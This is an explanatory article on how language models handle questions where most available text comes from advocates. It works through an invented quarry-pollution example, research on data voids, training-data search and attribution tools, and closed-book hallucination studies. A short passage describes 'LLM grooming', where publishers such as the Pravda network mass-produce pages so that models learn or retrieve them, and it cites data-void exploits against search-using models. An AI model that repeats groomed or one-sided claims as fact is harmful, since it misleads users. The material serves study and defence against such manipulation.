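# How AI models answer questions when most of what the web says comes from advocates

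## What a one-sided record is and how it reaches an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text, most of it from the web, and many also search the web while they answer. Who wrote that text matters little on a topic like the boiling point of water, where plenty of it comes from people with no stake in the answer. But in many smaller disputes, such as those over a local mine, a little-known supplement or a minor religious movement, the people who write about the subject are mostly for it or against it. A model that draws on their text can present one side's case as common knowledge.

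The record on a question is the text available about it. It is a *one-sided record* when most of that text comes from parties with a stake in one answer. An *advocate source* is a publisher that would argue for its side whether or not the claim at issue were true. The term describes the publisher's motives, so what an advocate publishes may still be correct. Sometimes only an advocate has investigated the question. An *independent source* has no stake in the answer and has not copied its account from another source in the record. If a newspaper with no stake in a dispute prints a press release word for word, it adds a page to the record but not an independent source.

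In an invented example, 40 web pages discuss whether a quarry polluted a small town's wells. Thirty come from a campaign group that blames the quarry, and 24 of those are reprints of a single press release. The other 6 are posts. The quarry company, which denies the charge, accounts for 6 more pages. The remaining 4 come from independent sources: a county water test, a court filing and two local news reports. The county found nitrate above the limit in 2 of 9 wells but did not identify the cause, which could be blasting residue or farm fertiliser.

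The campaigners may well be right about the quarry, and nobody in this example has to be lying. But the county's test neither confirms their claims nor clears the company, and a reader who came across the forty pages all at once could easily miss that.

### Rare topics and famous controversies

A topic can be rare without having a one-sided record. For *Data Voids* (2018), Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing and danah boyd of Microsoft Research and the research institute Data & Society searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. The search engines reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page held mostly automatic listings from weather, directory and land-price sites, with a few news stories and court records, and nobody was using those pages to argue for anything. A question about such a place is a *long-tail question*, one about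 something that appears in very few training documents. The main danger is that a model with so little information will make something up.

The quarry question is also a long-tail question, but the little text that exists leans one way. Almost any honest new page helps with a topic that is merely rare, whereas ten more reprints of the press release would make the quarry record worse. A rare topic can also become one-sided quickly. Golebiewski and boyd point out that anyone with a website and basic search optimisation could get onto the first page of search results for Harrold-Oklaunion.

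Famous controversies such as abortion and gun control are the opposite case, because each camp has written a great deal about them, and so have courts, academics and reporters. AI companies already train and score their models on questions of this sort. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Anthropic rated its Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94% for "even-handedness", against 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. We can infer little about the quarry from these scores. A model can be fair to two well-documented camps by drawing on the plentiful material about both, but most of the material that would correct the campaign's account of the quarry does not exist, or exists on four pages.

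One side can also dominate the search results for a practical question when the subject is as widely written about as abortion. In a talk published in *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (Tripodi and Moeller, 2025), the sociologist Francesca Tripodi described what people in North Carolina found when they searched for "abortion near me". Many of the top results were crisis pregnancy centres, which do not provide abortions and exist to dissuade people from having them.

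Language can have the same effect. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the Chinese web pages used to train a model will contain far more text from Beijing's side than from Taiwan's, because the population ratio is 60 to 1 and the Chinese government controls the major platforms. This is inferred from who publishes in Chinese rather than from a count of training pages, but it is plausible. In a milder case, described in *Same question, different history* (2026), pupils who ask a model in Portuguese about a disputed invention may get the Brazilian aviator Santos-Dumont as the answer, while pupils who ask in English may not. Whether the record is one-sided therefore depends on the particular question, the language it is asked in and often its wording, not just on the topic.

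### Data voids

Researchers on search engines have studied a close relative of the one-sided record since 2018. A *data void* is a search term or question for which little or no reliable material exists, so that whatever people have published dominates the results. Golebiewski coined the term. His first paper with boyd listed three types; the 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* has five:

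- Breaking news. Searches for a term jump before reporters have published much. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people organising on forums flooded Twitter and Reddit with posts linking him to Antifa, the left-wing protest movement, and soon influenced the first page of search results.
- Strategic new terms. Manipulators surround a phrase with their own pages and then push it into the news. "Crisis actor", as a label for supposedly fake victims of mass shootings, is the standard example.
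- Outdated terms. Most writers drop a phrase while the public goes on searching for it. "Social justice" once led mainly to activists and institutions, and later to hostile writing about "social justice warriors".
- Fragmented concepts. Different wordings for one subject lead to separate sets of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in the summer of 2018.
- Problematic queries. "Did the Holocaust happen?" brought up deniers' pages when little good material addressed the question in that form.

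The boundaries are not sharp. In its summary of the 2019 edition, the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe says conspiracy forums coined "crisis actors" after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase to people who play victims in emergency drills, which would make it an old term that conspiracy theorists took over.

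EC and colleagues also distinguish voids that come with a spike of public interest from those in the long tail, and this matters more here than the five kinds do. News organisations fill the first group, often within hours or days. In the long tail, few people search, few reporters look, and doubtful material can stand uncorrected for years. The quarry belongs in the long tail, since no wave of national coverage is coming.

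I think most readers would conclude that this literature applies only partly to ordinary disputes, because it is mainly about manipulators.

Golebiewski and boyd describe people who deliberately exploit one-sided records by sending others to search for topics on which "only one point of view will be represented". The quarry campaigners didn't do this; they sent out a press release, and it ran in 24 places. The 2018 paper included a type of void that reflects bias in society without anyone exploiting it, such as image searches for "CEO" that return dozens of white men. This type is the closest to the quarry case, but it is not a separate category among the five listed in 2019. As the extracts in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) make clear, search engines do not write web pages, so some voids stay open until somebody publishes something better, and this applies equally to the quarry.

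### Three routes from text to answer

The forty pages can reach an answer through pretraining, post-training or web search.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, mostly from the web. The developer gathers pages, filters out those that look poor or unsafe, removes duplicates and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable. The model doesn't keep the pages to look things up in, but wording that recurs across many pages changes those numbers more often than wording that occurs once. The press release may count only once if the developer's software recognizes all 24 reprints as duplicates, but some copies may get through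 if editors have changed the headline and cut a paragraph.

Outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including pages from the public web archive Common Crawl and from OpenAI's own crawler. It describes the most relevant sites only by type, such as "legal and government resources". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is similarly general. Both companies say their crawlers do not bypass paywalls. That could matter for the quarry, since a local newspaper may charge for its reports while a campaign group gives its press release away. Licensing deals may fill some of these gaps, though a small-town paper seems unlikely to get one.

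When a model replies from what it learned in training, without searching, it gives a *closed-book answer*.

*Post-training* is the later stage, when developers train the model to answer helpfully and follow rules of conduct. People or other models compare candidate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. Anthropic lists such preference data among its training material. Developers also write the rules down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the Spec's rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the model to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also says Anthropic might issue separate guidance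 on how to weight search results of differing reliability.

Post-training probably teaches a model almost nothing about the quarry itself. It affects whether the model attributes the accusation to the campaign group, hedges it or declines to repeat it. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is not evidence of how the models actually behave. Rules of conduct also can't provide the results of a water test that the model was never given.

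The third route is web search, which produces a *search-based answer*, one that a model writes after the system has fetched web pages and given it their text. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries, the system retrieves pages, and the model selects among them, sometimes over several rounds, before it writes. The answer may use a page's content without a link, cite it with a link, list the link without using the content, or omit the page.

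The wording of a query strongly affects what a search returns. In Tripodi's example, "noncitizen voting rights Washington State" brought up the state's own election office, while "illegal alien voter fraud Spokane WA" brought up a newspaper article almost two decades old. This was an illustration for a talk, not a controlled test, but a user who asks how the quarry poisoned the wells could steer a search in the same way.

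After retrieval, a model may show *repetition bias*, the tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often in the supplied text, regardless of who makes it. Some publishers try to exploit this through *LLM grooming*, which means publishing material in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. The 24 reprints are not grooming, because nobody placed them with models in mind, but a model that counts pages would respond to them in much the same way.

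A person using an ordinary search engine can see that the results are an odd mix of blogs and campaign pages, but Guerra and colleagues argue that a fluent answer hides those signs. Explicit warnings were never common, even on results pages. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that search engines of the 2010s tried to return something for every query and never indicated when there was too little information. Google later added a banner for results of doubtful quality. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries from social media and saw that banner on 0.021% of them in October 2023, 0.015% in March 2024 and none in September 2024, though the quality of the results had barely changed. Their classifier flagged 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as Google had.

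### Three ways an answer can fail

An answer may *invent*, meaning that it makes a false statement found in no source. Many writers call such an invention a hallucination. If a model reports that the state fined the quarry company, and neither the forty pages nor any other source mentions a fine, the model has invented it. Advocates don't cause this, and it can happen on any rare topic.

An answer may also state one side's claim as fact. For example, a model might write "Blasting at the quarry polluted the town's wells", which comes straight from the press release. Even if the claim is true, the model has dropped the words "the campaign group says", which were the reader's only clue to where it came from. Vaguer wording can mislead in a similar way. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists, among other slanted techniques, writing "experts agree" without naming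 an expert and presenting a partisan view as universally accepted. A model that sees 24 copies of one text could easily write "many reports confirm". A model can also make the same mistake in the company's favour, by stating as fact that the quarry was not responsible.

Finally, an answer may leave out what the other side or an independent source found. Suppose a model writes that the campaign group blames the quarry and that the company denies it, but omits what the county found when it tested the water. The answer looks fair because it includes both parties. This failure is the hardest to notice, because a reader who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong. Anthropic's rules for Claude list selective emphasis and technically true statements among the ways to create a false impression.

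A model can avoid some of these errors by *abstention*, which means declining to give all or part of an answer because the evidence does not support it. It would be reasonable for a model to decline to name the cause of the nitrate, but refusing to discuss the wells would leave out the only measurement anyone has made. A model can also state how sure it is. *Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its claims are true. When a well-calibrated model makes claims with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are true. On the quarry, such a model would state the measurement from the two wells confidently and leave the cause open.

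## Finding out who wrote the record

Judging whether an answer about the quarry is one-sided requires knowing what the record contains and who wrote it. To map a record, a researcher collects the pages, identifies who publishes each one and what that publisher has at stake, groups the copies, and counts once by page and once by origin. The *origin* of a page is the party or independent publisher whose account it carries, however many sites print that account. Mapping forty pages takes perhaps an afternoon, and most of the mistakes happen before the counting starts.

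### Mapping the quarry pages

The researcher writes the question down in neutral words, then searches for it in the words each party uses. Campaigners write about "poisoned wells", while the company prefers "groundwater compliance" at its "aggregates site". The county's report may use neither phrase and turn up only under "nitrate exceedance" and a well number. A search for "quarry poisoned wells" would return many copies of the press release and could miss the water test. The Vatican searches of 2018 split in the same way because, as Guerra and colleagues point out, search engines do not always connect rival terms. Searching for the names of the quarry, the road and the court case helps, because campaigners, the company and officials all have to use them. The researcher can stop when new wordings bring up only pages already on the list.

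Ready-made search links need some care because one shared by a campaigner may contain an operator such as "site:", which limits the results to one website. Robertson and colleagues found such operators in 1.5% of the shared queries they collected, including one that limited the search to fifteen chosen sites. Google does not tell the user that the filter is on. Results also change quickly. When the team repeated its searches after five months, only about 36% of the addresses returned for a typical query still appeared, so it helps to save a dated copy of every page.

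For each page, the researcher then looks up the publisher and its stake in the subject. Ownership notices, lists of funders and company registers are better evidence than tone, since anyone can write calmly and add statistics and citations. Published ratings of websites don't help much on obscure subjects. Robertson and colleagues looked at searches for which Google had once shown a quality warning, and they had no rating for 81 to 90% of the sites that came up.

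A neutral-looking site may also belong to a party. Suppose the quarry company's public relations firm ran one of the two local news sites. The company would then have seven pages instead of six, and the independent pages would drop to three. Links between sites sometimes reveal such a connection. Robertson and colleagues came across hundreds of keyword-heavy websites that linked heavily to one another and, as far as anyone can tell, had a single origin. All of them were related to the "Children's Immortality Project", whose creator holds that children die only because adults teach them about death.

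The next step is to find copies. Software finds identical texts easily. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) computed a short fingerprint of each document and treated documents with the same fingerprint as duplicates. But changing one comma changes the fingerprint, so this method misses reprints with a new headline. Near-duplicate detection instead breaks each text into short overlapping word sequences. It then computes a similarity score by dividing the number of sequences that two texts share by the number that occur in either. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) removed near-duplicates using a threshold of 0.85 for this score.

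A reprint can easily fall below that threshold. Suppose a press release contains 400 different five-word sequences, and an editor cuts a quarter of them and adds an introduction with 20 new ones. The two texts share 300 sequences out of 420, or 0.71, so the software would treat them as separate documents. A lower threshold would catch this reprint, but might also merge two separately reported stories that quote the same county statement at length. No sensible threshold will catch a release that a reporter has rewritten from scratch, so somebody has to read the pages and look for the same quotation, the same order of facts or, best of all, the same mistake.

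On the quarry, the two counts look like this:

| Who wrote it | Pages | Share of pages | Origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 30 | 75% | 1 |
| Quarry company | 6 | 15% | 1 |
| Independent sources | 4 | 10% | 4 |

The campaign group wrote all 24 reprints and 6 posts, so they count as one origin. Its pages outnumber those from independent sources by more than seven to one, but four of the six accounts are independent when counted by origin.

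Only the county measured the water, and it did not establish the cause, so the count of four to one should not be treated as a vote. The count of four also depends on judgements that another researcher might make differently. If both newspapers only rewrote the county's announcement, the number of independent sources would fall to two. The court filing is independent only if neither party wrote it; a complaint drafted by the campaign's lawyers would belong in the campaign's row. A map of a record should therefore list the reason for each page's grouping next to that page, so that others can check it.

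### Do search engines notice a void?

A search engine has already collected most of these pages, so it could in principle warn users when the results are poor. Google tried this with a banner for results of doubtful quality. Robertson and colleagues rarely found the banner in their audit, which is also the best evidence of how it behaved.

The team took its queries from search links that people had posted between 2006 and 2023, and ran them all from one location. About 1% of the searches brought up a banner, but nearly all of these said only that few pages matched the query well. In October 2023 the warning about quality appeared for just 301 queries, and by March 2024 it no longer appeared for 154 of them.

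The warning could also change within hours. In June 2024 the team repeated the 301 queries 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. Five queries returned no results. Of the rest, 40 showed the warning every time, 166 never showed it, and 90 showed it only some of the time. The researchers looked for a page or pair of pages whose presence would explain the change, but found no rule that covered every query.

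There is only anecdotal evidence on how rewording a query affected the warning. A search for "vril lizards", mythical parasites that supposedly control celebrities' brains, often brought up the warning. The singular "vril lizard" did not, although many of the results were the same. Searching for the singular in quotation marks brought up the warning, but a day later it no longer did. The team had planned a proper test in August 2024, with plurals, typing errors and added or removed quotation marks, but by then none of the queries produced a warning in any form. Williams (2025) notes in *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* that Google had made no announcement.

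Of the 301 queries in the sample with a Google warning, 141, or nearly half, appeared to lead to one network of sites, the Children's Immortality Project. The team also trained its own classifier on those 301 queries, so its estimate of how many voids Google missed depends partly on the same network. However, a simpler measure based on the sites' average rating gave a similar total.

The banner probably wouldn't have helped with the quarry even while it existed. It appeared mostly alongside low-rated websites and conspiracy keywords, and the quarry's sources (a campaign group, a company and two local papers) involve neither.

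### Searching the training text

The same mapping works on training data when the developer publishes it. Elazar and colleagues built tools to count and search text and applied them to ten open collections. In C4, a widely used one, the most common website supplied less than 0.05% of the pages. No publisher dominates such a collection overall, but a single group could still have written three quarters of its text about a particular quarry. Counting pages by website requires their web addresses, which only five of the ten collections had kept.

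About half the documents in the RedPajama collection were exact copies of another document, as were more than 60% of those in The Pile, whose makers repeated some sources on purpose. So a collection can be more lopsided on a question than the web is, or less lopsided if its makers removed copies carefully.

The most direct check is to search for a sentence from the press release. The search tool infini-gram does this quickly by keeping a list of every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in that list, so the program can count them without reading the whole collection. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and used it on 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl snapshots from January to March 2025. Anyone can paste a sentence into its public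 web page and get a count. The phrase should be at least five words long, because shorter ones often match by coincidence (*What to Forget in Unlearning?*, 2026).

Exact search misses small changes in wording, which can greatly affect the number of matches. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens for "olympics gold medalist" and found 838 matches; "olympic gold medalist", one letter shorter, had 95,816. Their tool finds both in one search by also accepting words with similar meanings and a few insertions or deletions. It still compares word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" and would miss a thorough rewrite of the press release.

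A researcher can measure how often a collection mentions the quarry by counting names instead of phrases. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as present whenever the two things it connects appeared in the same sentence, under any of their usual names. They accept that such a sentence may not state the fact. This shortcut is riskier in a dispute, because "the company denies that the quarry polluted the wells" contains the same names as the accusation. The count therefore can't show which side the collection favours.

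In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew large samples from open training sets and used classifiers to label political leaning and stance. Sampling works for national politics because any large sample will contain thousands of documents on it. But if forty pages about the quarry are among 3.2 billion documents, a random sample of a million has about a 1% chance of including any of them. The researcher has to search for those pages first and then judge their stance.

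### Tracing an answer back to its text

Tracing tools start with a model's answer and work back to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all of their training data. The tool finds the longest runs of words in an answer that also occur word for word in the training text, which is about 3.2 billion documents for the largest model. It keeps the runs made up of the rarest words, about 23 runs for an answer of typical length. It then fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how closely they fit the question and the answer. The whole process takes under five seconds.

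If an OLMo model repeated a line from the press release, the tool could show the user ten of the 24 reprints. That would be strong evidence that the wording was in the training data, but a user who didn't group the copies might mistake them for ten separate sources. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the model's sentence or that the document supports it.

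Rewording defeats this kind of tracing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a matching run, and on longer passages the tool fell well behind a method designed to handle such changes. Models rarely repeat a press release word for word, so the same problem probably affects answers in ordinary prose.

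Li and colleagues tested methods for tracing a model's answer to its source by meaning. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that do not exist, trained nine open models on them, and asked the models questions, some in disguised wording. The methods then had to find the article behind each answer among decoys that covered the same topic but lacked the fact. The best standard search method put a correct document in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a ranking model trained for the task did so 52.2% of the time. That is a modest result for a collection about a million times smaller than OLMo's.

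Other methods estimate how far training on each document pushed the model towards a given answer, instead of looking for documents that resemble the answer. Repetition makes this harder, which is a problem for one-sided records because many documents make the same claims. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a small model invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty, it found fewer than 10% of them. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. This seems to happen because only a few words in a document state the fact, and the methods average them with all the others. Scoring only the most relevant words, with a changed formula, raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points, so the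 problem may be fixable. The amount of computation is a separate obstacle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves similar passages instead of estimating the effect of removing a document, because that calculation is infeasible for a model of the size it studies.

### When the developer does not publish the text

Most people use models whose training text is secret. The developer has the data and could run a tool like OLMoTrace on such a model, but outsiders can't. They can search Common Crawl, which OpenAI lists among its sources, to confirm that the press release was available to collect, but not whether a quality filter discarded it, how many of the 24 reprints remained after duplicates were removed, whether a licensing deal brought in the local paper, or how often the model was trained on each text. Failing to find a text also proves little, because the public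 indexes cover only a few months of the crawl and developers also run their own crawlers.

Someone who finds 24 reprints in the open crawl and nothing about the county's test can make a reasonable guess at how a closed model will answer questions about the wells, but can check that guess only by asking the model.

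## Testing what a model knows without searching

Anyone who has mapped the forty pages about the quarry can turn off a model's web search and ask it about the wells. The answer may follow the campaign's account or the county's, or it may contain claims nobody wrote. These cases are hard to tell apart because models generally do badly on rare subjects, regardless of who wrote about them.

### Why accuracy falls on long-tail questions

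Every training document adjusts the same internal numbers, called parameters. A fact that appears on only three pages changes them slightly, and later documents about other things can undo those changes. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, tested this on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for only 17% of the elements that its training text mentioned least, although the text included those numbers. The team then added a small set of parameters that only documents on similar topics could change, and accuracy on the same elements rose to 83%.

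A model can also lose rare facts at later stages. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that many systems discard improbable tokens while writing an answer, and the correct but rare name may be among them.

Most later work builds on Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They took questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the training documents related to each one. They used an entity linker, a program that tags every person, place or thing in a text with a standard identifier, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of training text took about three weeks. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence.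 This measure is crude, because many documents that mention both don't contain the answer. When they read a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. The largest BLOOM model, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. On the rarest questions, the number of documents that mentioned only one of the two names did not predict accuracy. So pages that mention only the quarry's town would probably not help a model answer questions about the wells.

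People who could read the background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 collection, then trained it again from scratch without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, 100 from each frequency band. This removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few, because the first had mostly failed those too. The evidence of cause and effect is therefore weakest for questions with few relevant documents, like those about the quarry.

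Christoph and colleagues found the same pattern in eight small models that they trained on identical Wikipedia text. Accuracy was 26 to 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences and 79 to 89% on the rest. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measures a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views instead of counting documents. Its benchmark, PopQA, consists of questions made from entries in the database Wikidata. Giving the models retrieved text helped most with questions about unpopular subjects.

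More data of the same kind seems unlikely to solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that questions with little support in one usually had little in the others. They also extended the trend for BLOOM models of increasing size and estimated that matching human accuracy on rare questions would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM had. (The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller.) The trend line fitted the data closely, but the estimate depends on developers continuing to train models in the same way, and they have since changed their methods.

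### What current models recall

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, all hard enough that only an expert should know the answer. The model is told to decline if it is unsure. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining neither raises nor lowers it. A separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

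In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and scored around −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate but declined to answer more often, and had the top score, 4.8. *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' results page, showed a top score of 33 in April 2026. By late 2026, it showed Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The company revises its questions, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but revisions can hardly account for a rise of that size.

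Models still guess a lot. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 overall, answering about 22% of the questions wrong and declining or only partly answering about 10%. A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, and it must have declined almost everything it did not know.

How much a model invents also depends heavily on what the tester asks. Monperrus (2026) questioned 29 models about his own biography, and several, including the GPT-5 family, invented nothing. But the test covered only one person's life, and GPT-5 had been wrong on about half of the expert questions.

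A model may fail on a rare fact because it never learned the fact or because it can't retrieve it. To distinguish the two, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the answer, then having it continue the text or asking it a direct question. They tested recall by asking four questions without that text, two of them direct and two reversed so that the original subject became the answer. To count as recalling the fact, the model had to answer each of the four correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts.

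The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. The failures were concentrated among rare subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts they had otherwise missed.

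This means that some of what looked like missing knowledge in Kandpal and colleagues' result may have been knowledge the models had but didn't produce when asked. But every fact in this test came from Wikipedia, which developers value and often repeat in training. The quarry has no Wikipedia article, so a model may never have stored anything about it.

Research papers are a better guide to how well models know obscure subjects. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and checked almost 9,000 of the results. For 16 models of a standard design, the numbers of parameters and of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality was about 0.08 higher for topics with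 ten times as many publications and, within the Llama family, about 0.22 higher for models with ten times as many parameters. The link with model size is regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses obscure facts to estimate the size of closed models.

All these tests rely on there being one correct answer, so they can show that a model is likely to struggle with questions about the wells, but not which side it will favour.

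### Why facts seen once lead to invention

Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining leads models to invent some facts even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument is about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, though it can learn to add numbers it has never seen.

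The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collector nets 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further, similar statements would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. Pretraining rewards a model for producing text like its training text, which states birthdays without expressing doubt. The model will therefore give dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

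Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". The *singleton rate* is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With at least 99% probability, the share of wrong answers satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

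Here *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration. It takes the answers to which the model assigns a high probability and compares how often they occur in the model's output with how often they occur in the training text.

Suppose a collection contains 100 million birthday examples, and 20 million of them answer a question that no other example answers. The singleton rate is 0.20. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. If *δ* is 0.01, the model must be wrong at least 17% of the time. With 1 million examples and the same singleton rate, the minimum falls to about 7%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no minimum. The formula describes large classes of facts and can't predict an error rate for one quarry.

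The bound uses the number of facts a model saw only once because that number indicates how many similar facts the model never saw. This doesn't mean the model will get the facts it saw once wrong, as it may remember them perfectly well.

The proof assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact can be written in only one way, that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains, and that the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when some of these assumptions fail. The result also applies only to a pretrained model whose *δ* is small. Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, so a finished product does not have to invent answers, although many common tests give no credit for declining.

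In a dispute, the assumption that the training text is true fails. Kalai and colleagues briefly acknowledge that models repeat errors from their training text, but they don't include this in the proof. Repetition affects copied errors and invented facts differently. In the earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear more than once. The campaign's explanation for the nitrate appears in 24 reprints, so a model has a fair chance of learning it. The county's finding about 2 of 9 wells may appear only once or twice. Asked about the wells, the model could give the campaign's explanation accurately and make up the county's numbers.

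### Telling invention from repetition

If a model has seen almost no text on a question and doesn't decline to answer, it has to guess, and its guesses tend to change when the question is repeated. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If the model has seen a little text from one side, it may give the same answer every time because it has learned that side's account. A user who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is a guess or one side's account.

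Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, provide the closest evidence on how models recall disagreements. They searched web pages that a quality filter would normally discard, looking for facts on which sources differ, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. For each of 1,094 questions, they confirmed that reputable sources supported both answers, then put the questions to 32 models without search. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers 52.4% of the time, only one 45.3% of the time and neither 2.4% of the time. On government and civic affairs, probably the closest category to the quarry, the average model gave both answers to only 12% of questions.

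When more documents supported the more common answer, models were more likely to know something about the fact, but they often gave only that answer. The more documents supported the less common answer, the more likely models were to give both. An increase of one standard deviation in its support went with a 15-point rise in complete answers. If this applies to disputes, a second independent report of the county's test would help more than removing a few reprints. However, Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public collection rather than in each model's training data, and most of the disagreements were over details such as dates, with no campaign behind either answer.

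To test a model on the quarry, the tester uses the map of the record to write questions about details found only in the campaign's pages, details found only in the company's, and the county's results. Unusual details work best because they are easier to trace to a source. Suppose the press release says the quarry blasted on 61 days in one year, and no other page gives a figure. A model that answers "61" has very probably learned it from the press release or a copy, but a model that says blasting caused the nitrate might only be repeating what people often say about quarries. A few questions should have no answer, such as one about the size of a fine that nobody imposed.

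The tester turns search off and asks each question at least eight times, each time in a new conversation. Calderon and colleagues used eight answers per question, with the temperature set to 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Smith and colleagues mostly set it to 0 to get reproducible results, but that wouldn't work for this test because even a guess would come out much the same every time.

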